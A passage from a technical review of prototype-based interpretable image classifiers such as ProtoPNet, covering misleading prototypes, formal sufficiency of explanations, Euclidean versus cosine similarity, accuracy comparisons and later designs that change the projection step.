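Some prototypes were misleading. One showed red, webbed feet, so a person might expect it to match other web-footed birds. Hue mattered most, however, and shape had little influence. The highest-scoring test images from other species showed red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but it gave high scores to black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same to a person, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two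 on hue and one on texture.

There are no correct answers to check the method against, and smoothing the texture can also blur the shape. The average can also hide differences between images, since some photographs matched a prototype mainly because of its shape and others because of hue, texture or contrast. Nauta and colleagues say that the importance scores do not differ significantly between training and test images, but they support this with p-values far below 0.001, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The examples with other species are therefore better evidence than the statistics.

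In the red feet example, showing several patches for each prototype would help, because a reader could see that only the colour stays the same. But Elhadri and colleagues point out that the reader still has to guess what the patches have in common. LucidPPN, a more recent network, separates out the contribution of colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

Nauta and colleagues present their scores as an addition to ProtoPNet's design, not a replacement for it, and these scores depend on the network having a separate score for each prototype. A saliency map that highlighted a bird's feet would not show a matching example, so the reader would be less likely to notice that the network had ignored the webbing.

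### How many scores settle a prediction?

Even a reader who understands every match on display sees only a few of them. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether those few are enough to fix the predicted class. They use an invented network with two classes, emperor and royal penguins, and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight to emperor | Weight to royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
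|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Total for royal** | | | **115** | **115** |

The best match in both images is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. If the network displays only its best match, the two explanations are identical, even though the network classifies the first image as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor penguin.

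An abductive latent explanation avoids this. It is a set of facts about an image's similarities such that every image for which they hold gets the same class. To check a set, a program works out the lowest and highest value that each score could have given the listed facts. It then tests every rival class k against the predicted class c in the worst case:

$$\sum_j (w_{kj}-w_{cj})\,a_j^{*}\le 0$$

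Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight from prototype j to class k, and $a_j^{*}$ is the highest possible score of prototype j if its weight to the rival class is larger than its weight to the predicted class, and the lowest possible score otherwise. The set is sufficient if the inequality holds for every rival.

The simplest version lists the scores from highest to lowest, as described earlier. For the first penguin, if only the 8 is listed, every other score could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and the emperor could win by 96 points. Adding the next score, 3, limits the remaining three to at most 3. The emperor then gets at most 81 points and the royal penguin would still have 95, so two scores are enough.

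The three scores printed for the red-bellied woodpecker are not enough to show that it is the top-scoring species. Even if they are the highest of all 2,000 prototype scores and other-class weights are zero, they guarantee the species only 16.9 points. A rival with ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1.1 and a score just under 3.890, the lowest of the three, could reach 42.8.

Another version uses distances. A patch at a known distance from one prototype lies on a sphere around that prototype, and a second known distance restricts the patch to the intersection of two spheres. The program encloses this intersection in a smaller sphere. For two prototypes 1 apart and a patch at distances of 0.6 and 0.8, the new sphere has a radius of 0.48. The patch's distance to every other prototype must then be within 0.48 of that prototype's distance to the new sphere's centre. Once the collected facts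 are sufficient, the program removes any that are unnecessary.

#### Hundreds of scores per bird

*Beyond $L_2$*, by Soria and colleagues, later extended the method to other similarity measures and compared several networks. For ProtoPNet, listing scores from the top took an average of 314 prototypes per bird photograph (standard deviation 218), 199 on a dataset of flowers and 99 on one of cats and dogs. The version with spheres needed 1,349 facts per bird photograph, each concerning one patch and one prototype. It took about 41 minutes to compute, compared with one second for the simple list.

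PIP-Net needed only 18 scores on the birds, but 135 on the flowers and 131 on the pets. Its last layer has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so an unlisted prototype has fewer ways to change the result.

In the 2025 experiments, explanations of bird predictions needed 239 scores on average. The average was 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones, so a long explanation may indicate an uncertain prediction. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which list about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. For the car photographs, correct predictions needed only 12.3 scores on average, so many of them may have needed fewer than ten.

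The standard is also strict, because the guarantee covers every combination of scores within the computed limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. In the simple list, for example, all ten prototypes of a rival species could score just below the lowest listed value, even if they represent parts that never occur together. A shorter explanation can still accurately summarize one prediction, and a user who sees both woodpecker totals knows that the correct species won by 15.8 points.

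ProtoPNet's design makes it practical to guarantee that an explanation determines the prediction. For an ordinary network, the comparable method looks for a set of pixels that determines the prediction. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. ProtoPNet's last layer is a linear function of similarity scores, so a program can check each candidate explanation by addition.

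## Accuracy, and the switch from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity

ProtoPNet has to reach every prediction through its prototype scores, which could cost accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured the cost in 2019 by training six backbones with and without prototypes, on the same augmented set of cropped bird photographs. The table shows the mean test accuracy and standard deviation over three runs:

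| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Same backbone without prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% ± 0.2 | 74.6% ± 0.2 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% ± 0.2 | 75.1% ± 0.4 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% ± 0.1 | 82.3% ± 0.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 0.4 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% ± 0.2 | 80.5% ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% ± 0.3 | 82.2% ± 0.2 | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of both VGG networks and lowered that of the other four, for an average loss of 0.8 percentage points across all six. Accuracy fell mostly where the ordinary network was strong. The standard deviations cover only the variation between training runs. If Chen and colleagues used the test photographs to choose the best ProtoPNet models but did not do the same for the ordinary networks, the true average loss is somewhat larger.

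### Adding up several networks

Chen and colleagues got higher accuracy by adding the logits of several ProtoPNets with different backbones. The combined logit of class k is

$$v_k=\sum_{m}\sum_{j} w_{kj}^{(m)}\,g_j^{(m)}$$

where m runs over the networks and j over the prototypes of each network. A single network's logit is already a sum of weights times similarity scores, so the combined logit is a longer sum of the same kind. The user gets one scoring sheet per species, with 30 of the species' own prototypes if three networks take part. Averaging the networks' probabilities would not work this way, because softmax makes each probability depend on the logits of all the classes.

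Suppose three networks give the clay-colored sparrow logits of 12, 15 and 11, and the Brewer's sparrow logits of 14, 10 and 10. The first network alone would predict the Brewer's sparrow, but the summed logits are 38 for the clay-colored sparrow and 34 for the Brewer's sparrow, so the combined model predicts the clay-colored sparrow. The user can trace the 4-point lead to individual prototypes in all three networks.

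| Photographs | Backbones | Accuracy of each | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped birds | VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | 78.0%, 79.2%, 80.2% | 84.8% |
| Full photographs of birds | VGG-19, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161 | 72.7%, 74.4%, 75.7% | 80.8% |

On Stanford Cars, the combination of ProtoPNets built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 91.4%, and single ProtoPNets came within 3 percentage points of the same backbones without prototypes. B-CNN, which offers no explanations, had reached 85.1% on cropped birds and 91.3% on cars. The gap was wider on full photographs of birds, where MA-CNN, which highlights parts but has no prototypes, had reached 86.5%.

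Combining ordinary networks usually raises their accuracy too, so the combined figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. Combining networks also makes the scoring sheet longer, so it takes more time to check.

### Comparing directions instead of positions

Several later networks were more accurate than ProtoPNet. Two of them, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, changed the loss or the shape of the prototypes, but they also replaced the Euclidean distance with a measure that depends on angles. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, asked whether such gains came from the new designs or from better tuning. They went back to the original ProtoPNet and changed its similarity measure to cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

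$$\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|_2\,\|\mathbf{p}\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The numbers in ProtoPNet's latent patches are never negative, so once the prototypes have been projected onto latent patches, the similarity between a prototype and a patch lies between 0 and 1.

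Take a prototype (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, and two patches:

- The patch (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot product with the prototype is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. Its cosine similarity is 0.50 / (1 × 0.5) = 1. Its squared distance is 0.25, which gives a score of 1.61 under ProtoPNet's original formula (with ε = 0.0001).
- The patch (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5, and its dot product with the prototype is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. Its cosine similarity is 0.24 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. Its squared distance is only 0.02, which gives a score of 3.93.

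The original formula gives the second patch a higher score because it is closer to the prototype. With cosine similarity, the first patch scores higher because its numbers are in the same proportions as the prototype's, even though they are all twice as large.

### A search with equal computing time

Willard and colleagues gave every combination of backbone and similarity measure the same 12 days of processor time, running four training jobs at once for three days. They used full photographs and set aside 10% of the training images for validation. They chose the settings with a Bayesian tuning program, which builds a statistical model of how accuracy depends on the settings and uses it to pick the next ones to try.

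They also needed a new rule for ending a run, because accuracy can drop at each projection early in training and an ordinary rule might stop too soon. They measure validation accuracy just before and just after each projection, and end the run when neither figure has beaten its previous best for three projections in a row.

With all six backbones tested, even the first settings tried with cosine similarity outperformed the best Euclidean model from the entire search. The cosine searches for ProtoPNet also levelled off within 100 hours of processor time.

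Moffett and colleagues extended this work in a paper for the 2026 WACV conference, which compares the two measures in five designs. The table gives the accuracy on full bird photographs, with Euclidean distance first and cosine similarity second. The figures come from the *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* and are for the models that did best on validation images:

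| Design | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 69.2% → 78.6% | 84.5% → 86.5% | 69.2% → 73.4% |
| TesNet | 74.0% → 77.4% | 86.3% → 86.2% | 66.0% → 72.5% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 76.5% → 78.1% | 82.8% → 86.5% | 64.8% → 74.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 50.0% → 76.9% | 76.3% → 86.1% | 46.5% → 73.4% |
| ProtoTree | 40.5% → 64.2% | 73.6% → 82.5% | 12.4% → 57.0% |

Wang and colleagues built ST-ProtoPNet, which uses support and trivial prototypes. Cosine similarity gives higher accuracy than Euclidean distance in 14 of the 15 comparisons and is 0.1 points lower in the other. ResNet-50 does better than the other backbones partly because it was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, instead of ImageNet.

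With cosine similarity, the first four designs are within 1.7 points of one another on every backbone, and within 0.4 points on ResNet-50. This supports the suspicion that much of the progress since 2019 came from the similarity measure and the tuning, but only for birds. On Stanford Cars with a VGG-19 backbone, Moffett and colleagues' tuned ProtoPNet reached 82.3% with cosine similarity and 80.0% with Euclidean distance, while the published figures for TesNet and ST-ProtoPNet are 90.6% and 91.7%. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the original car dataset is no longer available and the copy they used has known labelling errors.

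### Why the Euclidean results fall below those of 2019

Moffett and colleagues' Euclidean ProtoPNets are much less accurate than the published ones. Two backbones allow a comparison:

| Backbone | 2019, cropped | 2019, full | Tuned Euclidean, full | Tuned cosine, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 72.7% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 75.7% | 69.2% | 78.6% |

Cropping explains about half of the shortfall. In 2019, using full photographs instead of cropped ones lowered accuracy by 5.3 points with VGG-19 and 4.4 points with DenseNet-161, which leaves 3.5 and 6.5 points of the shortfall that cropping does not explain.

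The shorter schedule is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference, since an epoch was a tenth as long as in the original code. Moffett and colleagues let the tuning program lengthen the schedule to give Euclidean distance a fair chance, but a long run used up more of the fixed budget. They also trained on 10% fewer photographs and, unlike the original code, did not use the test set to choose these models.

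Cosine similarity gains only 0.7 points with VGG-19 and 2.9 with DenseNet-161 over the 2019 networks for full photographs, instead of the 4.2 and 9.4 points in the comparison. The comparison also understates ProtoTree's accuracy with Euclidean distance. It lists 73.6% with ResNet-50, but the published figure is 82.2%, so the network in the comparison was poorly trained, and cosine similarity did little more than restore the published accuracy.

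The appendix describes the comparison as a test of how easy the networks are to optimise. The results are strong evidence on that question, but weaker evidence of how accurate a Euclidean network could become with unlimited training. A more extensive search by Willard and colleagues, which also varied the number of prototypes and added layers, raised the cosine version with DenseNet-161 to 80.7% accuracy on full photographs, 5.0 points above the 2019 result.

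Euclidean distance did badly in some cases, but with ResNet-50 it reached 84.5% accuracy, above the 81.1% that Willard and colleagues list as the earlier result for ProtoPNet.

### How much of the gain comes from normalising the vectors

Unlike cosine similarity, ProtoPNet's original score depends on the lengths of the vectors and passes the squared distance through a logarithm. Moffett and colleagues separated these two differences with a hybrid called normalised L2, which scales each vector to length 1 and then applies the original formula.

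For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2c, so the hybrid's score is

$$s=\log\frac{3-2c}{2-2c+\varepsilon}$$

This depends only on c, so for any one prototype the hybrid ranks patches in the same order as cosine similarity. Any difference in the results comes from the logarithm. In the earlier example, the patch with c = 1 scores 9.21 and the patch with c = 0.96 scores 2.60.

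The table compares the three versions of ProtoPNet, again with models chosen on validation images. The number of distinct prototypes is in brackets:

| Dataset and backbone | Euclidean | Normalised L2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DenseNet-161 | 69.2% (1,983) | 77.8% (713) | 78.6% (1,062) |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 84.5% (1,682) | 85.8% (1,555) | 86.5% (829) |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 69.2% (2,134) | 67.3% (2,134) | 73.4% (809) |
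| Dogs, DenseNet-161 | 81.5% (1,390) | 85.2% (1,381) | 86.3% (571) |
| Dogs, ResNet-50 | 83.5% (507) | 83.7% (1,224) | 84.7% (661) |
| Dogs, VGG-19 | 72.0% (1,521) | 75.0% (1,617) | 75.2% (1,057) |

Moffett and colleagues conclude that normalising explains most of the gain but not all of it. This is true on average, since normalising adds 2.5 points and the full switch to cosine similarity adds 4.1, but the share varies widely by network and dataset. Normalising accounts for 8.6 of the 9.4 points gained by DenseNet-161 on birds, but only 0.2 of the 1.2 gained by ResNet-50 on dogs, and it makes VGG-19 slightly worse on birds.

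One plausible reason normalising helps is that prototypes start closer to the patches. Under the original formula, a random patch and a random prototype are so far apart that a small move barely changes the score. After normalising, their cosine similarity of about 0.75 gives a squared distance of 0.5 and a score of 1.10, and a small move changes the score noticeably.

The logarithm still makes the score rise much faster for close matches than for middling ones. Raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.67 to the hybrid's score, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.01. With plain cosine similarity, both steps add 0.01. Training with the logarithm therefore favours improving matches that are already close.

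#### Clusters and collapsed dimensions

To find the cause, Moffett and colleagues examined the networks at the first projection. They divided the similarity between patches and prototypes of the right class by the similarity between patches and prototypes of wrong classes. The ratio was close to 1 for cosine similarity and often between 0.5 and 0.7 for Euclidean distance. They interpreted the higher ratio as a sign that cosine similarity gave a better cluster structure.

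The ratio is hard to compare across measures, though. Suppose a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the best prototype of its own class and 0.99 to the best prototype of a wrong class, which gives a ratio of 0.99. The hybrid's logarithmic scores for the same vectors are 3.26 and 3.93, which give a ratio of 0.83. If all the cosine similarities are fairly high, the ratio will be near 1 whether or not the classes are well separated. Moffett and colleagues recognised that the measures have different scales and repeated the test with several learning rates and depths, but this doesn't remove the problem.

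Moffett and colleagues also found more dimensional collapse in the Euclidean networks than in the cosine ones. In a network with dimensional collapse, many of the D numbers in a latent patch rise and fall together, so the patch carries less information than its depth suggests. To measure this, they found the directions in which the latent patches varied most and let each network classify images with only the first few, then with more and more. The Euclidean networks reached their final accuracy after fewer directions, while the cosine networks spread useful information over more of them. Normalised L2 was usually in between, but with VGG-19 it collapsed about as much as plain Euclidean distance, which matches its poor accuracy there. This is a correlation in a handful of networks, so it doesn't prove that collapse lowers accuracy.

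### Why the cosine networks have fewer prototypes

On birds, the cosine networks had at most about half as many distinct prototypes as the Euclidean ones. For example, the cosine network with ResNet-50 had 829, or about four per species.

Among the most accurate tenth of the ProtoPNets on birds, 29% to 39% of the initial prototypes remained distinct with cosine similarity, depending on the backbone, compared with 63% to 82% with Euclidean distance. The others became duplicates at projection. Exact duplicates were therefore far more common than in the DenseNet-121 network described under stage two.

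Normalising doesn't seem to be the cause, because normalised L2 has far fewer prototypes than Euclidean distance in only one of the six rows in the table above. The logarithm may keep prototypes apart by rewarding each one for a near-perfect match with a particular patch.

Having fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter, but it also means that cosine similarity worsens the redundancy other researchers try to prevent. Accuracy is still higher, so the lost prototypes probably added little.

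#### Tuning for the explanations as well

Willard and colleagues also ran searches that maximised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score. The score is the average of three measures between 0 and 1:

- **Sparsity** is the number of classes divided by the number of distinct prototypes, for prototypes that cover one cell.
- **Consistency** is the body-part measure described under stage one.
- **Stability** measures how little its activation changes when someone adds noise to the image.

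With cosine similarity and ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%. The network had only 253 prototypes for 200 species. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with DenseNet-161 and 0.6 with VGG-19, and the prototype score rose by about 13 points with both.

Much of this improvement probably comes from using fewer prototypes, because sparsity varied more between networks than the other two measures did. When a species has only one prototype, its explanation is quick to check but no longer includes separate comparisons for the head and the wing.

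The best evidence that cosine similarity makes the matches themselves easier to accept is a user study by Moffett and colleagues. People judged the cosine networks' matches more similar than the Euclidean networks' matches by a ratio of 3 to 2. This is a clear preference, but the Euclidean match still looked better in many cases.

### Prototypes as probability distributions

A prototype can also describe a spread of patches instead of a single point. In *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of prototype with those that use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, keeping ProtoPNet's architecture and changing only the prototypes. (This is a different Li from the one who built the 2017 autoencoder classifier.)

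A Gaussian prototype has a mean **μ** and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely patches may vary in each direction. Its similarity to a patch is the Gaussian probability density:

$$s=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\left(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\right)$$

If the standard deviation is σ in every direction, the exponent is −d²/(2σ²). A patch at a distance of 0.5 then scores 61% of the maximum when σ is 0.5, but about four millionths of it when σ is 0.1. Training can therefore adjust how close a patch must be to each prototype to score highly.

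HyperPG, their own design, does the same with angles. It learns an anchor vector, a preferred cosine similarity μ and a standard deviation σ. It scores a patch by how well its cosine similarity to the anchor fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at −1 and 1. The highest-scoring patches point the same way as the anchor if μ is 1, and form a ring 60 degrees away from it if μ is 0.5.

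| Prototypes | Birds, DenseNet-121 | Cars, ResNet-50 | Flowers, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 75.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Euclidean | 33.6% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| Gaussian | 45.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Cosine | 68.7% | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| HyperPG | 70.7% | 79.0% | 87.8% |

The order broadly matches Moffett and colleagues' results. On birds with ResNet-50, the Euclidean version took 200 epochs to converge, the Gaussian one 100, and the other two 30. With a vision transformer backbone, the Gaussian version reached 4.2% accuracy and the cosine version 69.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that transformers produce features in which direction matters much more than length.

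HyperPG is slightly more accurate than cosine similarity, but its explanations are weaker because two patches on opposite sides of a ring around the anchor can both get the highest score while being less like each other than either is like the anchor. Li and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the pictures of the different prototypes and conclude that interpretability doesn't suffer. But they also report that HyperPG's prototypes, like the Euclidean ones, did not stay specific to one class.

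#### Where the comparisons disagree

The Euclidean figures understate the accuracy ProtoPNet can reach. Chen and colleagues reached 80.2% on cropped birds and 74.4% on full photographs with the same DenseNet-121 backbone. On cars, Schlinge and colleagues got 82.6% from a Euclidean ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, compared with 36.2% here.

A change to the loss may explain part of this. Li and colleagues write the cluster and separation costs in terms of similarity, whereas the original costs use squared distance. If they trained the Euclidean version with these similarity-based costs, it lost the strong pull that squared distance exerts on distant prototypes. Their own explanation is that Euclidean distance loses meaning in high-dimensional spaces, where all points are far apart.

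Results also differ on whether more prototypes per class help. Li and colleagues found that adding them made Euclidean networks less accurate, while Chen and colleagues' network did better with ten per class than with five.

Schlinge and colleagues compared three complete designs with a ResNet-50 backbone, each tuned with 50 trials per dataset:

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
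| Birds, cropped | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Cars, cropped | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Ten kinds of animals, new backgrounds | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |

PIP-Net beats ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, which both use the Euclidean formula, on all three datasets. Li and colleagues list PIP-Net among the cosine networks, which would make this another win for cosine similarity. But according to Schlinge and colleagues, PIP-Net has no prototype vectors to compare with and assigns each patch to a prototype directly, using a softmax over the backbone's output. It also learns from pairs of altered copies of each image, so its lead could come as easily from its training method as from how it measures similarity.

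## Later models that change or drop the projection step

Projection makes each ProtoPNet prototype an exact copy of a patch from one training photograph. Some later networks keep this step but learn or organise their prototypes differently. Others represent a prototype with several patches, or leave out projection.

### Should a prototype be one real patch?

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) gives the usual argument for projection. After projection, the network still classifies by finding the best matches and adding up weighted scores, but each score now refers to a patch that a person can inspect. Jia and colleagues value projection for the same reason.

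Without projection, the training patch displayed for a prototype only resembles the vector the model uses in its calculation, as explained under stage two. With cosine similarity too, if the displayed patch and a patch in a new photograph each have a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype, their similarity to each other could be as low as 0.62.

In *ProtoS-ViT*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024) object that projection fits neither of two theories of how the brain represents concepts. In exemplar theory, the brain represents a concept with many remembered examples, while in prototype theory it forms an abstraction that need not match any of the examples. A vector copied from a single patch is neither a collection of examples nor an abstraction.

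This is a weak objection to using projection to explain a network, because the explanation has to match the network's calculation, whether or not people think the same way. ProtoPNet also has ten prototypes per class, so several real patches can represent one part, much as in the exemplar theory. The objection does point to a practical problem, though, since a single patch doesn't show which of its properties matters. A network can show more patches with or without projection.

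Projecting prototypes onto real patches also doesn't guarantee that they are useful. *MedicalPatchNet* includes a test of ProtoPNet on 668 chest X-rays with 14 possible labels. ProtoPNet's average AUROC was 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a random image with a label scores higher for that label than a random image without it.

### Learning prototypes before the labels are known

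ProtoPNet needs class labels from the start, because every prototype belongs to a class. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, delay the labels until after the prototypes have formed. They work mainly with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an encoder and 1,000 prototypes together on unlabelled ECGs. The loss favours similar prototype activations for two recordings from the same patient and different activations for other recordings. A second term spreads the prototypes out.
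2. Take a labelled dataset for a new task. For each prototype and label, compare the prototype's average activation on recordings with and without the label, and divide the difference by the typical spread.
3. Assign 14 prototypes to each label so that these association scores have the highest possible total, using each prototype at most once.
4. Project each assigned prototype onto the most similar segment of a training recording that has its label.
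5. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the similarity scores.

Step 3 assigns prototypes to all the labels at once. Suppose prototype A scores 1.5 for the first diagnosis and 1.4 for the second, while prototype B scores 1.3 and 0.2. Assigning A to the first diagnosis, where it scores highest, leaves B with the second, for a total of 1.7. Swapping them raises the total to 2.7. A standard algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total without any training, and adapting the prototypes to a new task takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

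On six ECG datasets, the frozen prototypes did slightly better than a prototype network trained from scratch on two and slightly worse on four. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder and prototypes before projection, the model beat training from scratch on all six datasets, by 0.004 to 0.025 in AUROC. Pretraining with labels was less useful than pretraining without them for tasks with new labels. On a dataset of structural heart disease, frozen prototypes reached an AUROC of 0.810 after pretraining without labels and 0.763 after pretraining with them.

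Seven final-year medical students also judged explanations for 20 ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated 91.4% of the frozen prototypes, which were learned without labels, as good examples of the diagnosis. The figure was 66.4% for the network trained from scratch, even though that network was more accurate on the dataset. The p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest possible with seven people in this test, so all seven must have favoured the frozen prototypes. The study left out wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a mistake.

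With 14 prototypes per label, the frozen network did worse on four of the six datasets than the same encoder without prototypes. Its prototypes also can't represent waveforms that were missing from the pretraining data. On audio, fine-tuning did better than training from scratch at classifying city sounds (82.0% against 75.6%) but worse at recognising emotions in speech (59.1% against 60.6%).

### Projecting each channel separately

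Climate and satellite data often stack unrelated measurements, such as wind and outgoing heat, as channels, unlike the red, green and blue channels of a photograph, which combine into one colour. The network in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* therefore passes each channel separately through a shared encoder and learns prototypes for each. It also projects each channel's prototypes separately, so the evidence for one prediction can combine a wind pattern from one day with a heat pattern from another.

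The user chooses the interval between projections for each task. The network projects every three training cycles for climate data and every two for satellite images, whereas ProtoPNet projects in every cycle. However, this network's cycles are much shorter than ProtoPNet's. In a test with handwritten digits, three cycles took six epochs.

That test used images with three channels. The first channel showed a random digit everywhere, the second showed an even digit on one side, and the third showed an odd digit on the same side. The label was the even digit if that side was the right and the odd digit if it was the left. Accuracy was 97.8% with separate prototypes, 68.5% with prototypes that covered all three channels together, and 93.7% for an ordinary network.

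Projection probably makes this task harder for joint prototypes. On the right side of an image labelled 2, the first channel can show any of ten digits and the third any of five. A joint prototype copied from a real patch shows one of these 50 combinations, and each class had only five prototypes. A prototype for the second channel alone can match the 2 in all 50. The task was designed to favor separate prototypes for each channel, so the gap is likely to be smaller on real data.

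The explanations mostly followed the labelling rule too, but for images labelled 8, the prototype that most often scored highest showed a 2.

### Several patches for one prototype

The prototypes in *This Looks Like Those* are balls, as described earlier, and all patches inside a ball get the same score. After stage one, the program displays the training patches inside each ball, so the network doesn't need projection.

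This works only if the balls contain training patches. ProtoPNet's cluster cost acts on only the closest prototype of an image's class, which can leave many balls empty. The new version sums the distances to the k closest prototypes, and another loss term keeps the balls small. The program then deletes any empty balls and refits the last layer.

The choice of k strongly affects how many balls contain patches. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 shared prototypes, only 50 balls contained patches when k was 1. Deleting the empty balls and refitting lowered accuracy on the birds from 85.2% to 67.7%. When k was 10, 188 balls contained patches, and deleting the empty ones barely changed accuracy. The starting radius also mattered, because balls that started too small often ended up empty.

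Applying the method to ProtoPNet changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three backbones, and people understood the explanations better. Participants recruited online saw explanations for a network's two most likely classes and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single patches, where guessing at random would give 50%.

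The ball also makes each prototype less precise, because two patches on opposite edges can be two radii apart and still get the same score.

### Averages of many patches

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, compute each prototype as the average of a cluster of patches:

1. Encode the training images with a frozen vision transformer, such as DINOv2, and discard the background patches.
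2. Divide each class's remaining patches among its three or five prototypes. The division makes the total similarity as high as possible while giving every prototype an equal share.
3. Move each prototype a little towards the mean of its share, and repeat with new images.
4. Fix the prototypes and train extra layers inside the backbone. The loss rewards correct classification and pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the class's other prototypes.

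The program still looks up the nearest training patch, but only to display it. The prototype keeps its average value.

Equal shares stop all the prototypes of a class from gathering on one part. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues drew a box around each prototype's best match and calculated how little the boxes overlapped, with 100% meaning no overlap. With five prototypes per class and a DINOv2 backbone, the results on the birds were:

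| Network | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Cluster averages | 94.5% | 90.8% |

TesNet copies its prototypes from training patches, as ProtoPNet does, but its training also pushes them toward being perpendicular to one another. Most of the gain in distinctiveness is therefore possible without dropping the projection step.

The method depends heavily on its clustering rules. In a separate comparison, the full method reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 64.3% when background patches were included and 9.3% without the constraints on how patches are divided among prototypes. Equal shares can also combine different body parts in one prototype. If a class has 60 wing patches, 20 head patches and 10 tail patches, three prototypes get 30 each. Two could then show wings, while the third would average heads and tails.

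Song and colleagues object that such averages do not correspond to real examples. They also adapted the method to ECGs, where its prototypes did no better than random ones in the same feature space.

### A learned codebook

The network in *ProtoQuant* learns a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors called codes. It is trained in two stages with the backbone frozen. The first stage, which uses no labels, matches each patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code to reduce its squared distance to the patch. The second stage learns non-negative weights from the codes to the classes. To classify an image, the network applies a softmax across all codes at each position, so a higher score for one code lowers the others, and then takes each code's maximum over the image.

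These prototypes are tied less closely to the training data than ProtoPNet's, although the paper describes them as grounded in it. A code has the lowest squared distance to its patches when it is at their mean. If the patches have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the best position for the code is 0.5, which matches none of them. The program shows the training patches nearest to the code, as it would for any other average. The paper's comparison table also counts ProtoS-ViT as grounded, although that network has no projection step.

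The method's main advantage is that it works with a large backbone that has already been trained. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 77.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the same backbone without prototypes. InfoDisent, another interpretable network, reached 67.8%. On the bird dataset, a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone reached 87.6% with the codebook and 88.4% without it. Freezing the backbone also cut the time per epoch by nearly half.

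Predictions were also more stable in a benchmark that alters parts of the image, where accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. The backbones differed, so the codebook may not account for the whole difference. The paper also reports nearly identical results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

However, explanations can be long because the frozen features spread information across many codes. Keeping only the ten highest-weighted codes per class lowered bird classification accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further fine-tuning raised it to 86.1%.

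### Networks with no projection

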